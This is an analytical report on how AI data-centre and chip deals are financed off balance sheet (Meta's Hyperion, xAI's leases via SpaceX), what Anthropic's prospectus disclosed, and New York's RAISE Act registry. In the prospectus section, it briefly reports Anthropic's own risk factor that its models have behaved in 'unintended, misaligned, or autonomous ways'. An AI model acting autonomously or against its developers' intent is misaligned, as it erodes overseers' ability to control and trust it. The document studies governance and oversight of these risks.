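1. It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
2. It must absorb losses, or has a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

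Alder Holdings would meet both conditions, so it would have to include Alder Property in its accounts. A lender that might suffer large losses but had no say in the business would meet only the second, so it would not have to include the company.

The test goes back to the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Iacone's *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron* recounts how Enron hid hundreds of millions of dollars of debt in separate entities. A company could then often leave such an entity out of its accounts if an independent investor had put up as little as 3% of the entity's funding. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, began to require consolidation by whoever stood to bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains. Banks structured their investment vehicles so that this calculation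 would not require them to consolidate. But when the vehicles could no longer borrow in 2007 and 2008, several banks took responsibility for them to protect their own reputations. Citigroup took on seven, with $49 billion of assets. In 2009 the board replaced the calculation with the present judgement about power and significant losses, and told companies to keep reviewing that judgement.

Meta plainly meets the second condition at Hyperion, since its guarantee could cost it many billions of dollars. In its 2026 report, however, Meta argues that it lacks the required power, because the decisions that most affect the venture are those about "remarketing" the campus, such as negotiating with later tenants and selling individual buildings. Meta does not control those decisions, so it concludes that it need not consolidate the venture.

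This reasoning has some logic. As long as Meta stays, its rent largely determines what the venture earns, so the venture's managers can make the biggest difference after Meta has left, when they have to find another use for the site. But Meta alone decides whether it leaves. It also manages construction of the site, whose design suits its needs. Jonathan Weil, a Wall Street Journal columnist who questioned Enron's accounting in 2000, found some of Meta's assumptions implausible for these reasons, according to McKenna. A defender of Meta could answer that every landlord depends on its largest tenant, and that a tenant's freedom to leave is different from running the landlord's business. The conclusion seems defensible under the wording of the rule, though a small change in what counts as the most important activity would reverse it.

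EY, Meta's auditor, accepted the company's conclusion but listed it as a "critical audit matter" in its report on the 2025 accounts. Auditors use this label for material items that required especially difficult judgement. EY wrote that checking Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required" to identify the activities that mattered most. The Wall Street Journal called the note a red flag. McKenna thinks this goes too far, because auditors also use the label for routine but complicated subjects such as uncertain taxes, and the standard doesn't link it to bad accounting. But the item was new that year and concerned a specific transaction, which makes it more informative than most such items.

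### What readers of the accounts can find out

A company that leaves a VIE out of its accounts must still describe it in the notes if its involvement is significant. The company must explain what the entity does and how it is financed, give the amounts in its own accounts that relate to the entity, and estimate the most it could lose. It must also explain the judgement behind leaving the entity out and report any support it gave without being contractually required to.

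Meta's note on Hyperion puts its maximum loss at $45.99 billion at the end of March 2026. The total combines:

- its investment so far, $2.37 billion;
- rent for the first four years, $12.31 billion;
- the guarantee, about $28 billion;
- money it has still to put into the venture, which by subtraction is about $3.3 billion.

Only the first item was on Meta's balance sheet. The total is far larger than any likely loss, since Meta will get to use a data centre in return for its rent and could lose the full guaranteed amount only if the campus became worthless. But an analyst who read the note would almost certainly see that Meta and the project depend heavily on each other.

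Some of the rent will enter Meta's balance sheet in 2029, because a tenant must record what it owes once a lease begins. Twenty years at the initial rent would total about $62 billion, but Meta has to count only the first four years unless it is reasonably certain to renew. In another note, Meta disclosed that it had signed leases worth $182.88 billion across all its projects that had not yet begun.

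The notes leave out much that a supervisor would want. Meta's omits the other conditions that must be met before the guarantee pays, and the threshold for each building in each year. Because Beignet sold its bonds privately, it did not have to register them with the SEC or publish a prospectus. The buyers could study the contracts before investing, but the public had to rely on Meta's summary and leaks to the press.

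Whether a report would cover Hyperion also depends on how it defines a related company. If Meta is right that it does not control the venture, Hyperion's owner is not its affiliate, and a report limited to affiliates would omit Meta's largest data centre. Europe's close-links rule for banks would only just include the venture, because Meta's 20% stake is right at the rule's threshold.

### How SpaceX came to record xAI's chip debt

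xAI used a separate company to buy chips, which lose value much faster than buildings. It had less choice than Meta. In July 2025 it had paid as much as 12.5% on a $5 billion package of debt, and press reports put its spending at $1 billion a month more than it earned, according to Longport, an investment site. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has backed most of Elon Musk's companies, proposed to raise $20 billion. Investors would put in $7.5 billion, including up to $2 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, and lenders would supply $12.5 billion. The vehicle would buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to xAI for several years.

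The plan became a series of smaller deals. Citing SpaceX's stock-market prospectus, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion* that xAI signed leases with Valor's companies in October 2025, January 2026 and April 2026, committing it to pay close to $20 billion over their terms. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a one-page summary for investors, gives the terms of one deal. In February 2026 a newly created company agreed to buy $5.4 billion of chips, using $3.5 billion of loans at 7.375% and $1.9 billion from Valor's investors. It leased the chips to xAI for five years.

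xAI became part of SpaceX the same month, and SpaceX guaranteed the payments. The lenders could now look to a profitable satellite business if xAI ran short. SpaceX's shareholders took on the risk in their place, without any new chips to show for it.

The accounts changed as well. In an ordinary sale and leaseback, a company sells something it owns, rents it back, and no longer counts it as its own. The accounting rules accept the sale only if the buyer really gains control. If the seller keeps control, the rules treat the cash it received as a loan secured on the goods. SpaceX's accounts describe the Valor arrangement as a "failed sale leaseback", so the company had to record the financing as debt. The amount grew as more chips arrived:

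| Date of the accounts or report | Valor financing that SpaceX recorded as debt |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $4.5 billion |
| Prospectus of May 2026 | $9 billion |
| Results for the third quarter of 2026 | about $13 billion |

The first figure comes from Pau and Weinberg's *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (2026), the second from Roytburg, and the third from Mint's *Elon Musk says SpaceX closed $40 billion debt deal for AI chips*.

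Roytburg infers from the accounts that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, refused to let the company treat the deals as normal leases. That may be right, but neither SpaceX nor Valor responded to the article. The contract is another possible explanation. Longport mentions that xAI would have an option to buy the chips, and a seller's right to buy goods back is a common reason for a sale to fail the accounting test.

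Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, and Valor's funds held about 7.3% of SpaceX before it listed its shares. In its prospectus, SpaceX stated that its dealings with Tesla were on terms no worse than an unrelated company would offer. It gave no such assurance about the Valor leases, as Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, pointed out to Roytburg. The omission does not prove that SpaceX overpaid. If SpaceX were a bank and Valor its affiliate, the leases would have had to meet the standard that SpaceX claimed for its Tesla dealings, but a 7.3% stake and one board seat probably do not amount to control.

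SpaceX has since tried a larger version. On 26 October 2026 it announced a lease worth about $40 billion for chips and related equipment, with an entity managed by the investment firm Apollo, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*. In December a vehicle called Saturn Funding Trust was preparing to sell $40.2 billion of securities to pay for the chips. Mint reports that the new structure should avoid another failed sale and leaseback. A representative of the rating agency KBRA expected the trust's debt to stay off SpaceX's balance sheet, but expected SpaceX to record liabilities once the leases began, according to UA.News' *Space company SpaceX raises $44 billion for Nvidia chips through SPV*.

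### What officials and campaigners have asked for

At a conference in December 2025, Ella Karafiat, a fellow in the office of the SEC's chief accountant, noted that data centre deals often have many parties and may involve VIEs. Karafiat advised companies to consider carefully who has power over such an entity, and who gains or loses from it, over its whole life. McKenna suggests that the SEC's staff raised the subject either because the sums had become too large to ignore or because a company had privately asked them to approve its accounting. Such requests are confidential, so the SEC may know more about these deals than investors do.

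In its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of the money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt, and warned that a fall in AI companies' share prices could then lead to losses on loans as well.

*Require Full-Deal Transparency*, by the AI Now Institute, a campaigning research group, calls on the federal government to prohibit listed companies from using separate vehicles to hide data centre investments, or else to investigate the terms fully. A prohibition would depend on a definition of "hide", and Meta could reply that it published its maximum loss. A rule requiring companies to publish the main contracts would be easier to write and would address most of the complaint, though companies would object that it helped their competitors.

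### Ordinary project finance or hidden debt

Companies have long paid for power stations, pipelines and toll roads through separate entities. Lenders accept repayment mainly from the project and charge for the risk. Sean McDevitt of the consultancy Arthur D. Little compares the Hyperion deal to a mortgage, which lets a family buy a larger house than it could pay for in cash. Arthur D. Little advised Meta on the deal, so McDevitt is not neutral, but the bond buyers were large professional investors. They received 6.58%, which Goldman describes as close to the yield on junk bonds, for debt that the rating agency S&P rated only one step below Meta's own. The high yield presumably compensated them for the deal's complexity and the chance that Meta would leave.

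Critics doubt that much of the risk has moved. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and a fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued on a podcast quoted by Bisnow that technology companies use these vehicles because they don't want rating agencies to look at their spending. In Meta's case S&P did look, and its rating reflected Meta's support for the project. A stronger criticism is that people who use only the headline figures would miss this debt. Meta had $58.75 billion of long-term bonds outstanding in March 2026, and counting Beignet's bonds would have raised that by almost half. Bloomberg's *Meta, xAI Spread Risks of AI Splurge With Off-Balance-Sheet Debt* (2025) calculates that half of the roughly $60 billion Meta raised for data centres in October 2025 would not appear as debt on its balance sheet.

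Shin's *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* goes further and compares Hyperion to the off-balance-sheet risks that preceded the 2008 crisis. Like the banks, Meta might have to pay for a vehicle it does not consolidate. But the banks' vehicles had to renew their borrowing every few weeks or months, and failed when lenders stopped renewing it. Beignet's bonds run until 2049, and its lenders cannot demand their money back just because they become nervous, so a sudden run of the kind that brought down Bear Stearns is much less likely.

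Hyperion on its own also looks affordable for Meta, which earned $26.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The danger would come from many similar promises. A slump in AI could lead Meta to leave several sites at once, and the same slump would reduce the value of each site. Adding up these promises requires knowing the terms of each one, and Meta discloses only some of those terms in its accounts.

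The idea that these arrangements hide debt fits xAI better than Meta. xAI was a private company that published no accounts, and it had to pay its rent from a business that was losing money. Outsiders learned how much of the chip financing counted as debt only because SpaceX wanted to sell shares to the public.

### When a financing problem becomes a safety problem

PIMCO could lose its entire investment in Hyperion without any AI model becoming more dangerous. The vehicles do not train AI models. Meta will run its own models at Hyperion as the tenant, so laws on frontier developers will apply to Meta there as they would in a building it owned.

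The financing could still affect safety by making a pause expensive. A developer that stopped training for six months after finding a worrying ability in a new model would still owe rent on the data centre and the chips. At Hyperion's initial rate, half a year's rent is about $1.5 billion, which Meta could pay from its advertising income. xAI was in a weaker position before the merger. It paid Valor's companies $857 million in the first two months of 2026, and a young developer with bills that large might struggle to leave its chips idle. The pressure has since eased, because SpaceX's AI unit made its first profit in the third quarter of 2026, largely by renting computing to other companies. There is no evidence that lease payments have led either company to shorten a safety test.

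Meta's right to leave, by contrast, may modestly benefit safety. A company that owned a $27 billion campus outright might feel obliged to keep it busy, whereas a tenant can reduce its computing every few years at a cost it can estimate in advance. The guarantee removes some of this benefit.

A default on the chips could cause a more direct problem by exposing the developer's model weights. Lenders with a claim on chips can usually take them and rent them to someone else, and a bankrupt developer's machines might still hold the weights. The developer would need time and staff to erase them, perhaps while it was laying off employees. An AI regulator would therefore want to know who may enter the building after a missed payment, how much notice they must give, and who has to confirm that the weights are gone. A lease could specify all of this, but neither accounting rules nor a private bond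 sale would require anyone to show those terms to the regulator.

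## Anthropic and SpaceX: what a stock-market listing reveals

xAI's chip leases became public because SpaceX wanted to sell shares. A company that lists on an American exchange must publish a prospectus about its business, owners, contracts and risks, and investors can sue if the document misleads them. SpaceX listed in June 2026. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Readers learned that it had committed itself to about $900 billion of spending, mostly on computing, which was roughly five times the total in its own earlier announcements. They also learned who controls it. But securities law exists to protect investors, so a company has to disclose a safety problem only if it would matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares or how to vote them.

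### What a listed company must publish about its group

Most of the rules are in the SEC's Regulation S-K, which covers the prospectus and the annual and quarterly reports that follow it. A company must list its subsidiaries and where each is incorporated, but it may omit those that, taken together as a single company, would not be "significant" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). A subsidiary is generally significant if it accounts for more than 10% of the group's assets, income or value. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, so on the asset test it could omit subsidiaries that together held $13 billion. That is far more than it costs to train a model with 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in New York and California law.

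The exemption does not cover banks, insurers or subsidiaries that another federal agency regulates. If Congress created a federal licence for AI developers, the list would apparently have to include any licensed subsidiary, however small.

The list covers only the filing company's subsidiaries. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, in eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, requires a "smaller reporting company" to list its parents as well. Anthropic and SpaceX are much too large to qualify, and their main owners appear instead in a table of people and companies with more than 5% of the voting shares.

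The same rule covers related-party dealings. A company must describe any transaction above $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest, and give that person's name and the approximate sums. Related persons are directors, senior executives, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and close relatives of any of them. For a lease, the company must count all remaining payments, so it cannot make a long lease look small by quoting one month's rent. Securities Law Blog's *Related Party Transactions* (2024) recounts several cases the SEC brought in 2023 over missing disclosures, including one against the ride-hailing company Lyft.

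A company must also file its most important contracts, including any on which the business substantially depends, such as a contract for most of the services it needs. It may black out terms that are immaterial and normally kept private. SEC staff can ask for the full text and require the company to restore anything it should not have removed. In the prospectus, the company also describes the cash it will need under existing contracts and the main risks to an investment.

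Once the shares are trading, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed class of voting shares must report it publicly. A buyer who may want influence files Schedule 13D, disclosing where the money came from and what they plan to do with the company. Passive investors file the shorter Schedule 13G, often weeks later. At Anthropic, 5% of the voting shares would cost tens of billions of dollars, so few investors will have to file.

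### From confidential draft to first trade

The SEC saw Anthropic's prospectus long before the public did:

- On 1 June 2026 the company submitted a confidential draft, as Anthropic (2026) announced the same day. It revised the draft five times over the summer and autumn.
- In late September Reuters obtained a copy and reported some of the figures.
- On 26 October Anthropic published the filing. It left blank its results for the third quarter, the price and number of shares, and the whole table of contractual obligations.
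- On 2 November it filled in the third-quarter results and the table.
- On 10 November it gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share and updated its commitments.
- On 18 November it set the price at $83. Trading opened the next day at $111.50.

American law requires a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, and Anthropic started on the fifteenth day. Outsiders therefore had three and a half weeks to study the document before trading began, compared with more than five months for the SEC.

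A blank in a preliminary prospectus is normally a figure that the company will supply later, although IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) described the missing total for commitments as "redacted". The third-quarter results are probably missing because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing and the accounts were unfinished. The empty table is harder to explain. The National Law Review (2026) found that it had been empty in the original draft and in all five confidential revisions, even though Anthropic changed its categories and expanded its footnotes between drafts. Unless the company sent the figures separately, SEC staff reviewed the document for almost five months without a total for Anthropic's largest obligations.

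The amendment of 2 November still lacked some ownership figures, the company's annualised revenue for October, and the number of shares insiders could sell on each of about 23 possible dates. This missing information matters very little to a safety regulator, though it matters a good deal to an investor.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Several of the named contracts grew between the draft that Reuters saw, which CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes, and the public filing, whose figures are in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026):

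| Supplier | Confidential draft | Filing of 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Google, to July 2033 | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion |
| Amazon, to April 2036 | $110 billion | $110 billion |
| Microsoft, to May 2033 | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion |
| SpaceX | up to $84.5 billion | up to $120.5 billion |

Anthropic also had about $161 billion of equipment leases connected with the chipmaker Broadcom, and agreements worth up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the total for the named contracts at roughly $637 billion.

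Other totals in the press differ because they count different things. Reuters' figure of $518 billion came from the draft and covered six partners. MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion, published on the day of the public filing, included spending that Anthropic might not have to make. Once the company had filled in its table, the total was $895.4 billion in the amendment of 2 November and $900.9 billion in that of 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The second figure updates the first, so it is the one to use. It covers purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, but excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements without a fixed price.

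Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and about $452 billion by the end of 2030, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026). Most of the rest runs to 2045. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, and a year's revenue at that pace would fall just short of the $70.7 billion. The company's cash and the $105 billion it raised around the listing would together pay for about half of what it owes by 2030. These commitments will look modest if revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent rate, roughly twelvefold in a year, but if growth stalls, Anthropic will have to borrow, sell more shares or renegotiate.

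Most of the money is payable whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. If it spends less with Amazon or Google than it promised, it must pay them the difference. A long pause in training would therefore save Anthropic little, although the draft described the SpaceX deals as largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. The filing disclosed a training pause that lasted a month, as well as security failures involving four models, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

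Little of this was public before the prospectus was published. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, compiled from public documents while the prospectus was still confidential, found computing commitments above $180 billion in Anthropic's announcements. A regulator who relied on those announcements would have missed about four-fifths of the total.

### Amazon and Google as investors, suppliers, sellers and rivals

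In the filing, Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon is the clearest example. It has invested about $18 billion and holds an economic stake of roughly 9%, Hindustan Times reports. Its Amazon Web Services division rents Anthropic the chips and data centres that Claude runs on, and sells Claude to its own customers. Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

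Amazon may invest up to $15 billion more, in instalments of $5 billion that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. This condition deserves a safety regulator's attention because slowing Anthropic's expansion out of caution could delay money from one of its largest backers.

Google has a similar set of roles. It sells computing on its own chips to Anthropic, offers Claude through its cloud service and competes with it through Gemini. Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven make chips or sell computing, so some of their investment may return to them as payment.

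Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through the cloud companies. In 2025 about $2.16 billion of its sales, or 47%, went through Amazon and Google, which kept around 16 cents of each dollar, according to Reuters reporting in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the share was 48%, including sales through Microsoft. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms, could favour their own models, and may have incentives that don't match its own. It also warns that losing access to their computing, or paying more for it, could damage its business.

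None of these suppliers controls Anthropic, so a report limited to affiliates would omit them all. Anthropic had to describe them because a prospectus must disclose material facts, and being unable to get chips would hurt the company no matter who owns the supplier. In this respect, securities law suits AI developers better than the ownership-based tools of bank and insurance regulators.

The rules aimed at large shareholders are less effective here. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has neither a director nor an observer on the board. The related-party rule covers holders of more than 5% of a class of *voting* securities (Securities Lawyer 101, 2014), so it probably does not apply to Amazon or Google, although their contracts with Anthropic total more than $220 billion. Amazon also would not have to file Schedule 13D if it increased its non-voting stake to the 12% that its agreement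 allows. Anthropic still described these relationships at length, but it had more freedom to choose the level of detail than if the rules had applied.

Without votes, Amazon and Google can't remove a director or block a decision to delay a model. But as suppliers, they could still put pressure on Anthropic by delivering late. There is no public evidence that either company has used its position to affect Anthropic's safety work.

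### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's voting rights are unusually complicated:

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | Generally none |
| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
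| E | Employees | Special matters only |

The founders' company decides ordinary questions by majority, so four of the seven founders can settle them. Each founder can sell or give away 98% of the shares they held at the listing before losing a vote in the founders' company, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The seven owned about 1.7 billion shares. If each kept 2%, they would together hold about 33 million of Anthropic's roughly 13 billion shares, or a quarter of 1%, and could still outvote everyone else. The rule lets them keep pledges to give away most of their wealth without handing control to whoever receives the shares. But they could also one day run the company with very little to lose if it did badly.

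The founders hold 50.1% of shareholder votes, but Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* points out that this does not give them control over the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The trust holds no economic stake, and its four directors are a majority of the board. On paper, then, public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or override the trust's directors, even if they all want to accept a takeover offer.

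It is less clear which of the two would win a serious dispute. A close reading of the filing, published in the newsletter thezvi, concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with employees' support, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That verdict may be harsh, since independent directors could still stop a reckless release. But the section on Class E shares gives reason to doubt that the trust has the last word.

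A regulator would probably have to treat both the founders' company and the trust as controlling Anthropic. Any other business that either of them controlled would then be Anthropic's affiliate. The prospectus has to mention such a business only if it deals with Anthropic or matters to investors for some other reason, and the rules don't require a full chart of the listing company's parent and sister companies.

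Anthropic also disclosed that it had issued 846,840,960 shares to a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary, apparently the vehicle for what it calls the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $70 billion, or a little under 5% of the company if everyone with a right to shares exercised it. The board can add up to another 2% each time the share price rises by another 50%.

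The subsidiary's own accounts could show the shares as a large asset, but the group's combined accounts would not, because a company cannot make itself richer by owning its own shares. The fund will have real money only when it sells shares to outsiders, and if Anthropic ran into trouble, those shares would lose value at the same time. This is no cause for alarm as long as nobody lends to the group because of the fund's wealth. FTX also counted its own tokens as assets, but it did so in secret, whereas Anthropic published the exact number of shares.

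### xAI inside SpaceX, and OpenAI still private

SpaceX's prospectus gave the public its first audited view of xAI, which had joined the group four months before the listing. Because Valor's founder is a SpaceX director, the related-party rule required SpaceX to describe the chip leases and what it was paying. If xAI had leased the same chips from an unrelated company, readers might have seen only a larger figure for debt.

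SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus a deal to rent computing to Anthropic, which was Anthropic's largest known contract at the time, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a reconstruction from public records by Augment, a marketplace for private shares. A company's listing can therefore reveal information about a private company it does business with, but only if their contract is large enough to matter to the company that lists.

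SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A decision involving $500 million would have been major for xAI when it was a separate company, but that sum is less than 0.03% of SpaceX's value. An AI developer inside a large listed group can therefore disclose less than one that lists by itself, although materiality depends on more than size and SpaceX reports its AI unit's results separately. The same is true of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI work. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has to publish what it spends on safety testing.

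OpenAI has not listed, so it publishes no prospectus. It has postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). When Fortune (2026) compared the two companies' finances in June, it could cite only "reports" that OpenAI's were weaker. Outsiders know who appoints OpenAI's board and the size of the largest stakes in the company. They also know of Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure plan whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. A prospectus would have to describe how much OpenAI itself must pay, whether it can cancel, and which directors or executives have an interest in the companies it deals with.

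Company announcements are a poor substitute for the disclosures that come with a listing. The commitments Anthropic announced added up to far less than it had promised. The headline figure for a project like Stargate, on the other hand, may be far more than OpenAI has to pay. Microsoft's accounts help somewhat because it is a listed company with a large stake in OpenAI, but Microsoft reports what matters to its own shareholders.

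### A safety regulator reading an investors' document

Liability is the best reason to trust a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover their losses from a company whose prospectus contains a material misstatement, even an unintentional one. Directors and the banks selling the shares are liable too, unless they investigated with proper care. After the listing, the chief executive and finance chief must certify each annual and quarterly report, and certify that they have controls to ensure that important information from consolidated subsidiaries reaches them. The certification about controls doesn't cover a vehicle that the company does not have to consolidate, which is what Meta argues Hyperion is.

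Anthropic listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, whereas insurers' parent companies often wrote "None" on their enterprise risk reports. The first risk factor is that Anthropic's models have behaved, and may again behave, in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. Mint suggests that these customers probably include other AI laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. No AI law required Anthropic to publish this information, which a safety regulator would want to know.

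A long list of risks can still be hard to use. Listing a risk protects the company from lawsuits if it happens, so lawyers have good reason to include every risk and little reason to rank them. thezvi complains that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down what it would sacrifice for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious motive to do that. A general warning that models can misbehave does not show whether Anthropic tested a particular model properly.

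The legal test for disclosure further limits what a listing reveals. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, wants disclosure to consist of what a reasonable investor would consider important in an investment or voting decision (Atkins, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*). Suppose Anthropic cut $200 million from safety testing. The company was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so the saving would be about 0.02% of its value, and profits would rise slightly. Unless the cut made a lawsuit or a loss of customers likely, Anthropic could reasonably leave it out of its disclosures. Investors care about disasters, but they can lose no more than they paid for their shares, and a model that helped someone build a weapon could do much greater harm to people who own no shares.

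The SEC also can't do much with what it learns about safety. Its staff can ask a company to explain a vague sentence or produce an unredacted contract, which they must later return or destroy. They cannot inspect a model, order a test or delay a release. Shareholders can sue over a misleading statement about safety if the share price falls, but someone injured by a model has no claim under these rules.

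The SEC is also trying to reduce what companies must disclose. In May 2026 it proposed letting them report every six months instead of every quarter (Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026)). An AI developer's obligations can change a lot in six months. Anthropic's commitments to Google, Microsoft and SpaceX alone grew by up to $53 billion between its confidential draft and its public filing. Atkins and a senior colleague have also suggested standard wording for common risks, or legal protection for companies that describe risks more briefly (Mondaq's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026)). Shorter risk sections would be easier to read, but standard wording would suit a new industry badly because its most important risks are the ones other industries are least likely to share. One commissioner has suggested raising the $120,000 threshold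 for related-party dealings, but this would make little difference because the chip leases would exceed any plausible threshold. Final versions of some of the changes may come in early 2027, and a later administration could reverse them (A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026)).

All these duties begin only when a company sells securities to the public or lists them, and a successful AI developer can put that off for years. Anthropic was founded in 2021 but published no accounts until October 2026. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion from private investors, at a valuation of $965 billion, without having to publish a prospectus.

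## New York's RAISE Act: a register of owners

A private company like OpenAI can raise tens of billions of dollars without publishing a list of its owners, but from 1 January 2027 it will have to give one to the State of New York. The state's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to register with an office of the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which also regulates New York's banks and insurers. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a listed one must name only owners of 50% or more, so the register may contain very little about Anthropic or SpaceX. The Act does not require developers to describe their subsidiaries, sister companies or finances, though DFS probably has the power to ask for this information.

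### From the first bill to the portal

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Act in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models and required each of them to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, so she agreed on changes with the legislature before signing it that December. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. It brought the Act close to California's law on frontier AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also dropped the yearly audit and replaced the spending test with one based on revenue.

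The amendment also made a new office within DFS, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), responsible for the Act. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that DFS now has direct authority over large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance. Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and DFS staff with technology and cybersecurity experience are working on the Act until more people join. The governor also said that the state could go further and require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", as Spangler reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

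DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and DFS told large developers to register by 1 January. A week later New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was still hiring. DFS has a public information page for developers, but the portal is behind a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether DIGIT's form goes beyond the statute.

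### What section 1428 requires

The rules on registration are in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces. It has six subdivisions:

1. No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs.
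2. DIGIT sets the form of the statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". The developer renews it every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially.
3. The statement must give the developer's identity and business names, its main address and its New York offices, its larger owners, and three contacts for questions from government.
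4. DFS divides the cost of running the Act among the large developers in "pro rata shares".
5. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct a false one. It can also recover unpaid costs.
6. DIGIT publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts.

The disclosure statement is a registration rather than a licence. A European bank supervisor can reject an applicant if its owners or affiliates would prevent effective supervision. Section 1428 gives DIGIT no comparable ground for refusing a statement, so a developer with worrying owners may operate as long as it names them and pays.

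The daily fine of $1,000 is trivial for companies of this size. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every half-second in the third quarter of 2026. But the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a document that the Act requires. A disclosure statement arguably counts as such a document, although section 1428 refers to filing it and sets a separate fine. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that did not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A large company would probably register anyway, because its lawyers would not want it to openly break a state law.

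The legislature also left the division of costs vague. "Pro rata" could mean equal shares, or shares in proportion to revenue, computing or the number of models. The difference hardly matters for Google, but it might for a developer just above the $500 million threshold.

Section 1428 requires developers to report material changes but sets no deadline for doing so. It also requires them to list who owns at least 5%, but not how much each owner holds. If an investor in a private developer increased its stake from 6% to 45%, the list of names would stay the same, and the developer could argue that nothing it had reported had changed. At a listed developer, a buyer could go from nothing to 49% without ever appearing on the list. DIGIT could fairly easily set a deadline and ask for percentages.

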